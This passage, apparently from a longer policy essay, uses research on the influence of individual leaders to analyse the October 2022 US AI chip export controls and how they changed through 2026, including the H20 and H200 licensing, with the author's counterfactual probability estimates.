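Berry and Fowler's results for US governors are more relevant to the decision on SB 1047. Differences between governors explained 18 to 20 percent of the variation in state revenue, spending and federal aid, although the result for spending was not statistically significant. Berry and Fowler detected no effect on income or employment. Adjusting for party barely changed the results on public finance, so governors of the same party must have differed from one another.

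Other office-holders seem to matter less. Miller's *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice* applied the shuffling method to chief judges of state supreme courts and found no evidence that their personal leadership affected consensus on the court. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives influence their firms' performance, so the 30 percent that executives credit to themselves seems too high.

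### Close elections

Chance also largely decides who takes office after a very close election. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) studied 915 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat won between 48 and 52 percent of the vote. In income, education and most other respects, districts that narrowly elected a Democrat closely resembled those that narrowly elected a Republican, so later differences in how their representatives voted in Congress were probably due to who won.

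Lee and colleagues scored members' voting from 0 to 100, with higher scores being more liberal, based on about 20 prominent votes in each two-year Congress. Narrowly elected Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than narrowly elected Republicans, even though they represented very similar districts. That gap is equivalent to voting differently on about nine or ten of the 20 issues.

The effect continued into the next term. The party that barely won had a 0.48 higher chance of winning the seat again, which by itself predicts a gap in scores of about 22.8 (47.6 × 0.48) after the next election. The actual gap was 21.2, so the party's advantage in keeping the seat explains essentially all of it. Lee and colleagues concluded that members in a weak electoral position did not moderate their votes. A narrow win therefore produced a full change of policy position rather than a compromise.

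Button (2018) obtained the same results in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, using newer methods and data up to 2012. Research described by LSE (2015) suggests the consequences can last for decades, because members often win re-election repeatedly and keep voting as they did at the start.

But the 20 prominent votes exaggerate how often party matters. Lee and colleagues also counted how often members voted with the Democratic leader across all issues, and on that measure the gap after the next election was only about 13 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.48 implies a gap of about 27 points in the first term.

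### From growth and roll calls to one regulation

No comparable study covers hundreds of AI regulations, so these results are only a starting point. They may understate what an individual can do to a single rule, because growth depends on harvests, world prices and millions of private decisions, while an official can rewrite a threshold in an afternoon. Jones and Olken describe growth as a high bar, since a leader could influence many policies without visibly changing the economy.

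Other differences suggest that individuals had less influence over the AI decisions. All four came from democratic governments, where courts, legislatures and parties limit what any one person can do. Most of the officials involved also had far less power than a head of government. The House results concern how members voted, and replacing one of the 435 members seldom changes whether a bill passes.

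An average effect is also weak evidence about a particular case. *Leader Value Added* makes this criticism of Jones and Olken's work, and when it estimated each leader's contribution separately, it found few that were statistically significant. The average effect could be large even if Newsom, or any other named person, made no difference.

Studies of single policy proposals would help. *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers* (Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses close Swiss elections between candidates who disagreed about a given proposal to estimate how representatives influence the public vote on it. This was possible because parliament and the public vote on the same proposals in Switzerland. The AI decisions offer no comparable set of elections.

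A rough starting range is better than none. The two ranges here cover only the official's own choice, not whether anyone else would have restored the result. If the realistic replacement belongs to the other party, the author estimates dependence at 0.25 to 0.5, which roughly follows the House gaps of 27 and 47.6 points. For a replacement from the same party, the estimate is 0.1 to 0.4. This range is lower because party colleagues share many voters, donors and advisers, but it overlaps with the first because governors of the same party differed noticeably. Strong evidence about a particular decision can justify a figure well outside either range.

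### Questions to ask when someone gets the credit

- Who would realistically have held the post otherwise, and what had that person said about the issue beforehand?
- What did this person change that nobody else had proposed?
- Does anyone who gains nothing from the claim support it?
- How many votes would have had to switch at the last moment when the outcome was open?
- How likely did informed people think the alternative was before the decision?
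- Did other governments do the same without being copied or pressured?
- If this person had failed, who would have tried again, and with what power?

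## The October 2022 chip export controls and the officials behind them

The October 2022 chip rule has two familiar explanations. One is that American pressure on Chinese technology had been rising for years under presidents of both parties, so any administration would eventually have issued a similar rule. The other is that a few officials with unusual beliefs about AI brought a plan into the White House and persuaded President Biden to approve it.

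These explanations fit different parts of the decision. The rule limited sales of chipmaking equipment and banned sales of advanced AI chips to anyone in China. The US government also acted before its allies had agreed to join, and in October 2022 rather than a year later. The same person may have been decisive for one part and made no difference to another.

### Pressure on Chinese companies before 2021

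The United States had tried narrower restrictions first. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but shell companies helped the military get them anyway, according to CSIS. In 2018 US officials persuaded the Dutch government not to let the chip-equipment maker ASML sell its most advanced machines to Chinese factories, as Sheehan recounts in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022).

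In 2019 the Trump administration added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to supply. Huawei could still buy advanced chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and companies argued that goods shipped from abroad were not American exports. In *Walling Off China*, a 2025 Wire China account based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, Gregory Allen of CSIS calls the episode "a humbling experience" for the administration.

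The Trump administration responded in 2020 by applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. This stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, from selling to Huawei, because TSMC's factories used American technology. In WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* (2025), Kevin Wolf, an export control official under Obama, recalls that everybody expected such a novel control to stop with Huawei. Alan Estevez, who later ran export controls for Biden, says in the same article, "we started using it like candy". The Trump administration also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List.

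By January 2021, the legal powers existed and the Dutch had cooperated once. But these steps all targeted named companies or a few types of machine, so a Chinese firm that wasn't on a list could still buy the best AI chips.

### What the future officials had proposed

Several people who designed the 2022 rule had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It opened in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, among other causes. Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director, and its scholars included Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan.

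WIRED describes three 2020 papers by Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan. In February, Chhabra and his coauthors recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate the terms for exporting leading AI chips to China. In April, Khan and a coauthor argued for controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China would remain "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips". In August, Buchanan identified computing power as a key input to AI and warned that the United States was running out of time to restrict China's access to it.

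The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, reached a similar position. Its 750-page report, published in 2021, called for the United States and its allies to coordinate export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. Matheny sat on the commission, and Chris McGuire, a State Department official, led its research.

The case for controlling equipment while still selling chips rested on how the industry improves. As Sheehan explains, chip designers, factories and toolmakers improve their products by working together. Chinese designers had little reason to work with weaker Chinese factories while they could use excellent ones in Taiwan, and Chinese toolmakers struggled to find customers while Chinese factories could buy foreign tools. Selling to China therefore kept it dependent, whereas a ban on chips would push Chinese companies to work with one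 another.

This distinction helps show who mattered. CSET and a commission that answered to Congress had proposed equipment controls, and the Trump administration had taken cruder steps in that direction. A ban on selling AI chips to all of China was a much bigger step, and Khan's argument for keeping China reliant on foreign chips weighed against it. Chhabra's and Buchanan's papers came closer, but neither amounted to the 2022 policy, and the ban took shape after the two had entered government.

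### Twenty-one months inside the government

Matheny became a deputy assistant to the president, and Chhabra became senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy and security staff. Khan, Buchanan and McGuire also joined the administration. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed their work. The Wire China reports that officials already had instructions during the presidential transition to begin work on equipment controls.

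According to WIRED, some officials soon concluded that keeping China dependent was no longer enough, since Chinese developers could buy the best American chips and train powerful models on them. Chivvis and Hsia, in a study of Biden's China policy for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), write that the NSC team assumed AI abilities would rise steeply with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. In the summer of 2021 the NSC's Principals Committee, where the cabinet's senior security officials meet, approved a strategy paper along these lines.

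An initial plan was ready by late 2021. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party that year, Sullivan asked why the United States shouldn't use the foreign direct product rule against Russia if it was planning to use it against China. Russia was then massing troops on Ukraine's border, and the United States used the rule against Russia first, in February 2022.

Meanwhile, the departments all accepted that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go and how well the controls would work, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Treasury was the most vocal opponent of the NSC's plan. Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought China would catch up regardless and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward their view, and the US Trade Representative's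 office was also on the Treasury's side. The Defense, State and Energy departments sided with the NSC.

Biden sided with the NSC. He told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the controls, although his instruction on technological competition with China in general was "Go for the jugular". The Wire China dates his approval to early 2022, while the Carnegie Endowment describes a debate that slowed the final decision and made the rollout more cautious. He probably approved the policy early in the year, and the departments kept arguing over its details.

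Estevez took charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security that spring, after more than three decades at the Pentagon. Over breakfast, Chhabra and Matheny told him they were planning something big and would need his help. He remembers that the White House wanted to restrict more items and Commerce wanted a more tailored rule. "Tarun and I argued all the time," he told WIRED, but they agreed on the direction.

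By the summer Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China sent almost two hundred military aircraft into the island's air defence zone in the week after she left, and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

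Sullivan explained the change of policy on 16 September. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in certain technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The full rule followed three weeks later.

### What the thresholds covered

The ban applied only to chips that both performed at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchanged at least 600 gigabytes of data per second, so a chip that performed 1,000 trillion operations but exchanged only 500 gigabytes per second stayed legal. Connection speed mattered because training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly share their results. Nvidia soon used this gap to design versions of its chips that it could legally sell in China.

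The rule's chipmaking thresholds covered three types of product. The nanometre (nm) figures describe generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced technology.

| Type of chip made | Where the restrictions began |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, which process data | 16 or 14 nm and below, or any three-dimensional transistor design |
| DRAM, or short-term memory | 18 nm and below |
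| NAND, or long-term storage | 128 layers and above |

SMIC had only just begun mass production at 14 nm, eight years after Intel. Officials chose a threshold that threatened factories already in operation. They could have chosen one that China hadn't reached, which would have sounded stricter but done no harm. The rule also barred Americans from servicing machines at the factories it covered and stopped exports of components that China might use to build its own machines. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, expected the ban on American services to do outsized damage, because these machines need frequent maintenance.

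### Going ahead without the Dutch and the Japanese

American officials had been discussing equipment limits with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden's inauguration. The United States could impose the chip ban without them, since practically every advanced chip factory in the world uses some American equipment and so fell under the foreign direct product rule. But it needed their cooperation to limit equipment. It restricted about 11 types of tool that only American firms made, but Rasser and Wolf judged that Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands could produce substitutes within months.

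The Dutch had already agreed to withhold ASML's most advanced machines, but they considered tools used mostly for commercial chips too indirect a military threat. They also had money at stake, since China provided nearly 15 percent of ASML's revenue. Japan was more sympathetic but had no reason to act unless the Dutch did. In an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, the New York Times (2022) reported that some allied governments privately wanted similar limits but feared Chinese retaliation, so a US rule spared them from imposing the limits themselves.

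Twenty days after issuing the rule, Estevez explained why he had not waited in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He said that the allies kept asking the United States to have "skin in the game", and that hurting American companies first was a "down payment". He also said the timing "just worked out, frankly."

The talks did speed up afterwards. In January 2023 Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, the US government's guest house, and gave them three arrows stitched onto white cloth, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month both countries had agreed to restrict equipment exports. Kazuto Suzuki, who teaches technology policy at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan had its own worries about Chinese military AI but was clearly "following American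 footsteps". The agreement is therefore poor evidence that any government in Washington's position would have done the same.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Most of the people who have described these events took part in them. The New York Times interviewed two dozen current and former officials and industry executives in 2022, WIRED spoke to more than ten former officials and policy experts, and the Carnegie Endowment interviewed 33 former Biden officials. These samples are not independent, since many of the interviewees are anonymous and may appear in several accounts, and the Carnegie study also cites The Wire China. The Carnegie study warns of possible "self-aggrandizements" by its interviewees.

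In October 2022, Ambrose's *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* named Sullivan as an architect of the controls. The later accounts give more credit to Chhabra, who now leads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic and still argues publicly for strict controls.

A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra knew what he was doing from his first day and stretched the existing law "as far as it could go". This is better evidence of Chhabra's importance than his friends' testimony, because Commerce had wanted a narrower rule and an official from that department had less reason to flatter him. Estevez's memory of constant arguments also suggests that he was important. Both accounts show that Chhabra pushed hard and skilfully, but neither shows that the policy would have failed without him. Many officials push hard and skilfully on work that someone else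 would have finished.

### Military fears and beliefs about AI

The argument that the whole rule was coming anyway starts with China's military. American intelligence reports described China using supercomputers and AI to develop hypersonic weapons, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aimed to give its armed forces the best commercial technology. If the military could buy chips through shell companies, as it had done with Intel's processors, then a ban on military sales could work only if it covered all sales to China. This reasoning doesn't depend on any unusual belief about AI, and Sheehan describes security analysts debating a wider chip ban before the rule appeared.

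Congress was also pushing for tighter export controls. In August 2018 it had passed a law requiring agencies to identify emerging technologies that needed to be controlled. Republicans welcomed the 2022 rule and asked the administration to go further. Michael McCaul, the incoming chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, urged it to get Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls.

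The case that the small group's beliefs mattered starts with facts the military argument doesn't explain. Chinese shell companies had been buying restricted American processors for years without provoking a national ban. Sheehan's leverage argument had serious supporters, including the Treasury. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis said the US decision not to sell AI chips to China at all was one of the biggest surprises. Some of the officials also told WIRED that they were thinking about artificial general intelligence, a system that surpasses people in all intellectual fields. They feared that whichever country built such a system first might use it to build still better ones and leave everyone else too far behind to catch up.

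Those recollections may be unreliable, because they date from 2025, well after ChatGPT had made such fears common in Washington, and people tend to overestimate how much they foresaw. In October 2022 Estevez talked about radar, precision-guided weapons and surveillance, and the officials who spoke to the New York Times talked about hypersonic weapons and code-breaking. But Buchanan had published his argument about computing power in 2020, so at least that belief predates the controls. Officials also had a legal reason to stress weapons in public, since export controls must be justified on national security or foreign policy grounds.

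The thresholds themselves don't settle the matter. Fast connections between chips help with training AI models, but supercomputers that simulate missiles need them too.

Military fears seem enough to explain tougher limits on Chinese supercomputer centres and advanced factories. They explain less well why the United States stopped selling its best AI chips to every company in China, against the Treasury's advice and before most people had heard of large language models. The beliefs of Chhabra and his colleagues probably mattered in that decision, though other officials might have reached the same policy later for ordinary military reasons.

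### Five ways it might have gone differently

**Other people in Chhabra's and Matheny's posts.** In the smallest version of this change, other Democratic security officials hold both jobs, and Sullivan, Khan, Buchanan and McGuire keep theirs. The author estimates its nearness at 0.1 to 0.3. Appointments depend partly on chance, but the administration hired at least five people from the same circle, so it was evidently looking for people like them.

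The equipment limits would almost certainly have been adopted anyway, because the groundwork existed and so many others wanted them. The chip ban would have been less certain. Khan or McGuire might have proposed it, and the Pentagon had its own worries about Chinese military computing, but someone would still have had to keep four departments united against opposition from the Treasury and the chip industry. If nobody had managed that by the end of 2022, ChatGPT's success would probably have revived the idea in 2023, with Republican support. Nvidia would have fought it then with far more money at stake. The author estimates dependence at 0.4 to 0.7 for a chip ban by the end of 2022, and at 0.2 to 0.45 for one by the end of 2024. The later figure is close to the general range of 0.1 to 0.4 for a replacement from the same party.

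Without CSET, more would have changed, because the whole group would have been scattered. But that scenario departs much further from what happened, and there is no good way to tell how the same people would have spent those years.

**Commerce and the Treasury win the argument.** Biden heard both sides, so this was a real option, but it still looks fairly distant, at 0.1 to 0.25. In Schneider and Zhang's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (2022), Wolf explains that at least the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy must clear any rule the bureau publishes. Three of those four sided with the NSC, and the Treasury isn't on the list. By Estevez's own account, Raimondo had also picked him to head the bureau partly for his national security outlook, so he was not a natural supporter of the narrower approach.

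The outcome would have depended on whose version Biden chose. The Treasury's reasoning would have kept the best American chips on sale to China, though Commerce's probably wouldn't have. When officials revised the rule in 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell something about as good as the A800, a weakened chip Nvidia had made for China, but not the A100 or H100. A ban already existed by then, which may have changed what everyone considered moderate. The author estimates dependence for the chip ban at 0.3 to 0.6.

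**The clash over Taiwan could have been avoided** if Pelosi had not visited in August 2022 or if China had reacted more mildly. The author puts the chance of this, as of early July 2022, at 0.3 to 0.5. One former official told the Carnegie Endowment that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response to it, though it made steps already under way more urgent. Biden had approved the policy months earlier and the H100 was about to reach customers, so avoiding the clash would probably have delayed the controls by only weeks or a few months. Whether the rule appeared by the end of 2022 therefore depended only weakly on the clash (a dependence of 0.1 to 0.3).

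**Trump wins in 2020.** Biden won Arizona by 10,457 votes, Georgia by 11,779 and Wisconsin by 20,682. If about 21,500 of his voters, divided among those states in proportion to the margins, had switched to Trump, each candidate would have had 269 electoral votes. The House would then have chosen the president with one vote per state delegation, and Republicans controlled most delegations. Few national elections could have been changed by switching fewer votes. But forecasters considered Biden a clear favourite before the vote, so the author puts nearness at 0.1 to 0.35.

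A second Trump term from 2021 would very likely have continued the campaign against Chinese chipmaking. Nazak Nikakhtar, who oversaw export controls in his first administration, told GZERO (2024) that Biden's rules "fall short" and that broader ones were needed. But she said this two years after the October rule had changed what counted as tough, so her view is weaker evidence about the chip ban. Trump's officials had also removed the telecoms company ZTE from the Entity List and licensed some older technology to Huawei and SMIC. In 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a weaker AI chip to China in return for a share of the revenue. The author estimates dependence at 0.1 to 0.25 for the equipment limits and 0.35 to 0.65 for the chip ban.

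**The White House waits for its allies.** Biden's team generally preferred to announce such measures jointly, as it had done with sanctions on Russia. There was also a reasonable case for waiting, because the computation used to train leading models was doubling about every ten months, by the estimate Rasser and Wolf discuss, and a later ban might have hurt China more. They replied that nobody could reliably forecast a later ban's effect, because researchers might find ways to train models with less computation. The author puts the chance that the White House would have decided to wait until at least the spring of 2023 at 0.2 to 0.4.

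Waiting might not have produced a joint announcement. The Dutch and Japanese moved faster once American companies were losing sales, and without that example the talks might have dragged on until Washington lost patience and acted alone anyway. This puts dependence at 0.4 to 0.7.

### Estimates for each part

The ranges below are the author's own, and products are rounded to two decimal places. "By 2024" means that the United States would have had a comparable countrywide restriction in force by the end of 2024.

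| Part of the decision | What changes | Nearness | Dependence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment limits by 2024 | Chhabra and Matheny not in post | 0.1–0.3 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Equipment limits by 2024 | Trump wins in 2020 | 0.1–0.35 | 0.1–0.25 | 0.01–0.09 |
| AI chip ban by 2024 | Chhabra and Matheny not in post | 0.1–0.3 | 0.2–0.45 | 0.02–0.14 |
| AI chip ban by 2024 | Commerce and the Treasury prevail | 0.1–0.25 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.03–0.15 |
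| AI chip ban by 2024 | Trump wins in 2020 | 0.1–0.35 | 0.35–0.65 | 0.04–0.23 |
| Acting before allies agreed | White House decides to wait | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.7 | 0.08–0.28 |
| Chip ban in force by end of 2022 | No clash over Taiwan | 0.3–0.5 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Chip ban in force by end of 2022 | Chhabra and Matheny not in post | 0.1–0.3 | 0.4–0.7 | 0.04–0.21 |

The three products for the chip ban by 2024 can't be added together, because a Trump victory would have made the other two changes irrelevant, and without Chhabra the Treasury would have had a better chance of persuading Biden. Allowing for this, the author estimates a total chance of 0.1 to 0.4, as seen from the summer of 2020, that Chinese companies could still have bought America's best AI chips at the end of 2024.

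## How the chip controls fared from 2023 to 2026

Chinese companies could not legally buy America's best AI chips at the end of 2024, and they still couldn't in December 2026. But in between, the US government licensed the sale to China of hundreds of thousands of chips that the October 2022 rule would have blocked. How far the 2022 choice bound later governments therefore differs between the ban on chips, the limits on chipmaking equipment and the legal method behind both.

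### Repairs in 2023 and 2024

Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, below the limit, but kept enough processing power to be useful for AI. Officials then argued for months about where to set a new limit. Commerce's proposal for a chip close to the A800 failed because the White House and the other three departments involved rejected it, according to The Wire China.

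The October 2023 update banned both chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that officials dropped the test of connection speed, which companies had found easy to get around, and lowered the limit on processing performance from 4,800 to 1,600 on the bureau's scale. They also added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, so companies couldn't escape the rule by making chips smaller. The update covered 43 more countries and the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China.

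In 2022 the Treasury wanted to keep America's best chips on sale to China. By 2023 officials were arguing only about how closely the chips Nvidia sold there could match the banned ones, so the first rule had moved the starting point of the debate. This is weak evidence that the rule could constrain a later government, because the same president and many of the same officials were still in office.

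The United States tightened the controls further in December 2024. An AI processor often has to wait for data, so designers pair it with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data far faster than ordinary memory. The new rule stopped sales of this memory to China, covering a generation that Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered and all later ones. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment from abroad, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands, and the bureau added 140 companies to the Entity List. Part of the reason for these changes was a phone Huawei released in September 2023, which contained a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made on older machines by building up each pattern in several exposures.

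### The worldwide rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. Officials feared that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates, so the rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also covered the weights, or parameters, of certain AI models.

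Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass", and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, demanded its repeal in a post on X in May 2025. Five days later Commerce announced it was dropping the rule, which would have taken effect within days. Industry and some partner governments had protested, and no company had yet had to change its business to comply, so the administration could abandon the rule with little difficulty.

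The withdrawal left Chinese companies able to rent Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad, especially in Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplies about 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22 percent. If those estimates are roughly right, China gets nearly half of its AI computing power in ways that the ban on direct sales has not stopped.

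Controls on AI models themselves have not lasted. The US government never enforced the diffusion rule's control on model weights. In June 2026 it restricted exports of one of Anthropic's models, then reversed that decision. In November it formally deleted the legal category for model weights along with most of the diffusion rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

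### The H20 and the turn to bargaining

Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the Biden rules. The Trump administration halted its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Trump settled on 15 percent of the revenue as the price for allowing the sales.

A Trump administration official told The Wire China that this was still a tightening, because the H20 had needed no licence under Biden. That is formally true. Biden's former officials reply that they would eventually have banned the chip, which nobody can verify.

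The bigger change was in the controls' purpose. Biden's officials had always defended them as a matter of national security. In May 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of chip design software because China had suspended exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets. It lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to resume some sales.

Many of the people who might have objected had lost or left their jobs. Trump fired the National Security Council's senior director for technology in April 2025, and the administration later closed his directorate, which had led the work on the 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences.

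### Many licences for the H200, few deliveries

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025 and said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Under a Commerce rule that followed in January 2026, officials would consider each application for such a licence on its merits, whereas previously they had been expected to refuse.

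The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so Trump had allowed China to buy an improved version of the chip that Biden's officials hurried to keep out in August 2022. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports that the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip by late 2026. That gap is close to the lead of a couple of generations that was the standard until Sullivan gave it up in 2022.

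Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. The other departments had been able to stop Commerce from loosening the rule in 2023, but their objections were no longer decisive by 2026.

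Between December 2025 and May 2026, the bureau approved the export of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. These figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as having alleged military ties, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips.

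Hardly any of these chips had arrived by the summer. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 by May 2026 but had received none. In July Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

Chinese restrictions were one cause of the slow deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Nvidia said in an August filing to the US financial regulator that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia wanted these sales, so it had no obvious reason to invent an obstacle. US rules also slowed deliveries, because sellers had to meet security requirements and show that US customers had adequate supply. Nobody has published figures that separate the two causes.

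Legal deliveries of the H200 up to July 2026 would have been almost the same if Trump had never lifted the ban. Beijing's restrictions fit the critics' early warning that Chinese chip designers would take over Nvidia's customers, but the restrictions don't show that the controls caused the shift. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China was determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another" and that buying American chips would only help it in the meantime. He has an interest in the matter because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

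### Would the H20 have gone back on sale without Huang?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, while bans protect competitors such as Huawei. Nvidia's lobbyists had little success under Biden. One former Commerce official told The Wire China that they "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have done better by helping to decide where to draw it.

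Under Trump, Huang could speak directly to the president. Expansión's *De los chips para China a su regreso a Nvidia* (2026) reports that the two first met in January 2025 and that the government reconsidered some chip restrictions after Huang dined at Trump's Florida residence that April. Even so, H20 sales stayed on hold until July. In August Trump called the H20 "obsolete", which two analysts thought sounded like Nvidia's private talking points.

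The evidence is stronger for the H200. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump had personally negotiated the government's cut with Huang. The account comes from Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. Meeks opposes the policy and was relaying closed-door testimony, but Teter had little reason to exaggerate his employer's influence. The magazine also reports that Huang told lawmakers Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project before the approval. The timing alone doesn't show that the gift affected the decision.

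In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his testimony to the Senate, Huang (2026) described a more modest role, writing that the "U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia complies. He was about to face senators who thought he had too much influence, so he had good reason to understate it.

Several people besides Huang could have put the H20 back on sale. Trump was already trading export restrictions for rare earths, and he relaxed the software controls and the chip ban in the same month. Sacks opposed what he called overzealous regulation, and the White House had an interest in the revenue. But Beijing restricted the H20 a year later, which would be odd if it had badly wanted the concession. The sales may have mattered more to Nvidia than to the Chinese negotiators, which would make Huang the more likely cause of the reversal. However, the Chinese government may have wanted the chips in 2025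 and later changed its mind, or it may have wanted the US to relax export controls in principle, whether or not anyone bought the H20.

The smallest useful change is that Huang never gained direct access to Trump, and Nvidia had to argue its case through lobbyists and the Commerce Department. The author puts the nearness of that change, as of January 2025, at only 0.1 to 0.3, because Trump deals readily with business leaders and Nvidia was one of the most valuable companies in the world. The author estimates dependence at 0.2 to 0.4 for the return of the H20 by the end of 2025, and at 0.3 to 0.6 for permission to sell the H200 by the end of 2026. Multiplying nearness by dependence gives 0.02 to 0.12 for the H20 and 0.03 to 0.18 for the H200. The trade talks would probably have brought back the H20 without Huang, though perhaps later and without the 15 percent payment.

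Nvidia was briefly without Jensen Huang after he resigned on November 12, 2026, during a board investigation connected to his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. American authorities had been investigating whether Megaspeed sent chips on to China. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China. But IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in the policy.

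By then the permission seems to have stayed in place without Huang's help, although the evidence for this is weak. He returned after 11 days, and Trump had called him twice in the meantime (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### The rule of November 2026

The scandal drew attention to another obstacle, delay at the Commerce Department. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported on 11 November that Trump had approved new curbs three times and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held them up. Bessent also blamed Commerce for the delay, saying the department "has the pen".

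On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on remote access written by the National Security Council and the Treasury, according to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury had once been the chip ban's leading opponent.

The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips destined for any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That equals 2,500 chips at the 2022 performance limit of 4,800. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

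Trump had approved action before the scandal broke, so Huang's troubles probably affected when this rule was issued more than whether it was. If Lutnick had been able to continue stalling, Chinese companies might have kept their rented chips for many more months.

The rule has a less secure legal basis than the 2022 rule. The bureau had advised companies that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, and it had asked Congress to change the law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has authority to impose every part of the rule without that change.

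### Congress has complained more than it has legislated

The Remote Access Security Act, which would have settled the question, has some support in both parties but has not become law. The Chip Security Act may pass as part of the annual defence bill in December 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. This bill, which Nvidia has opposed, would require makers of advanced AI chips to verify where their chips are and report any diversion. That would help against smuggling but leave the president free to decide which chips China may buy.

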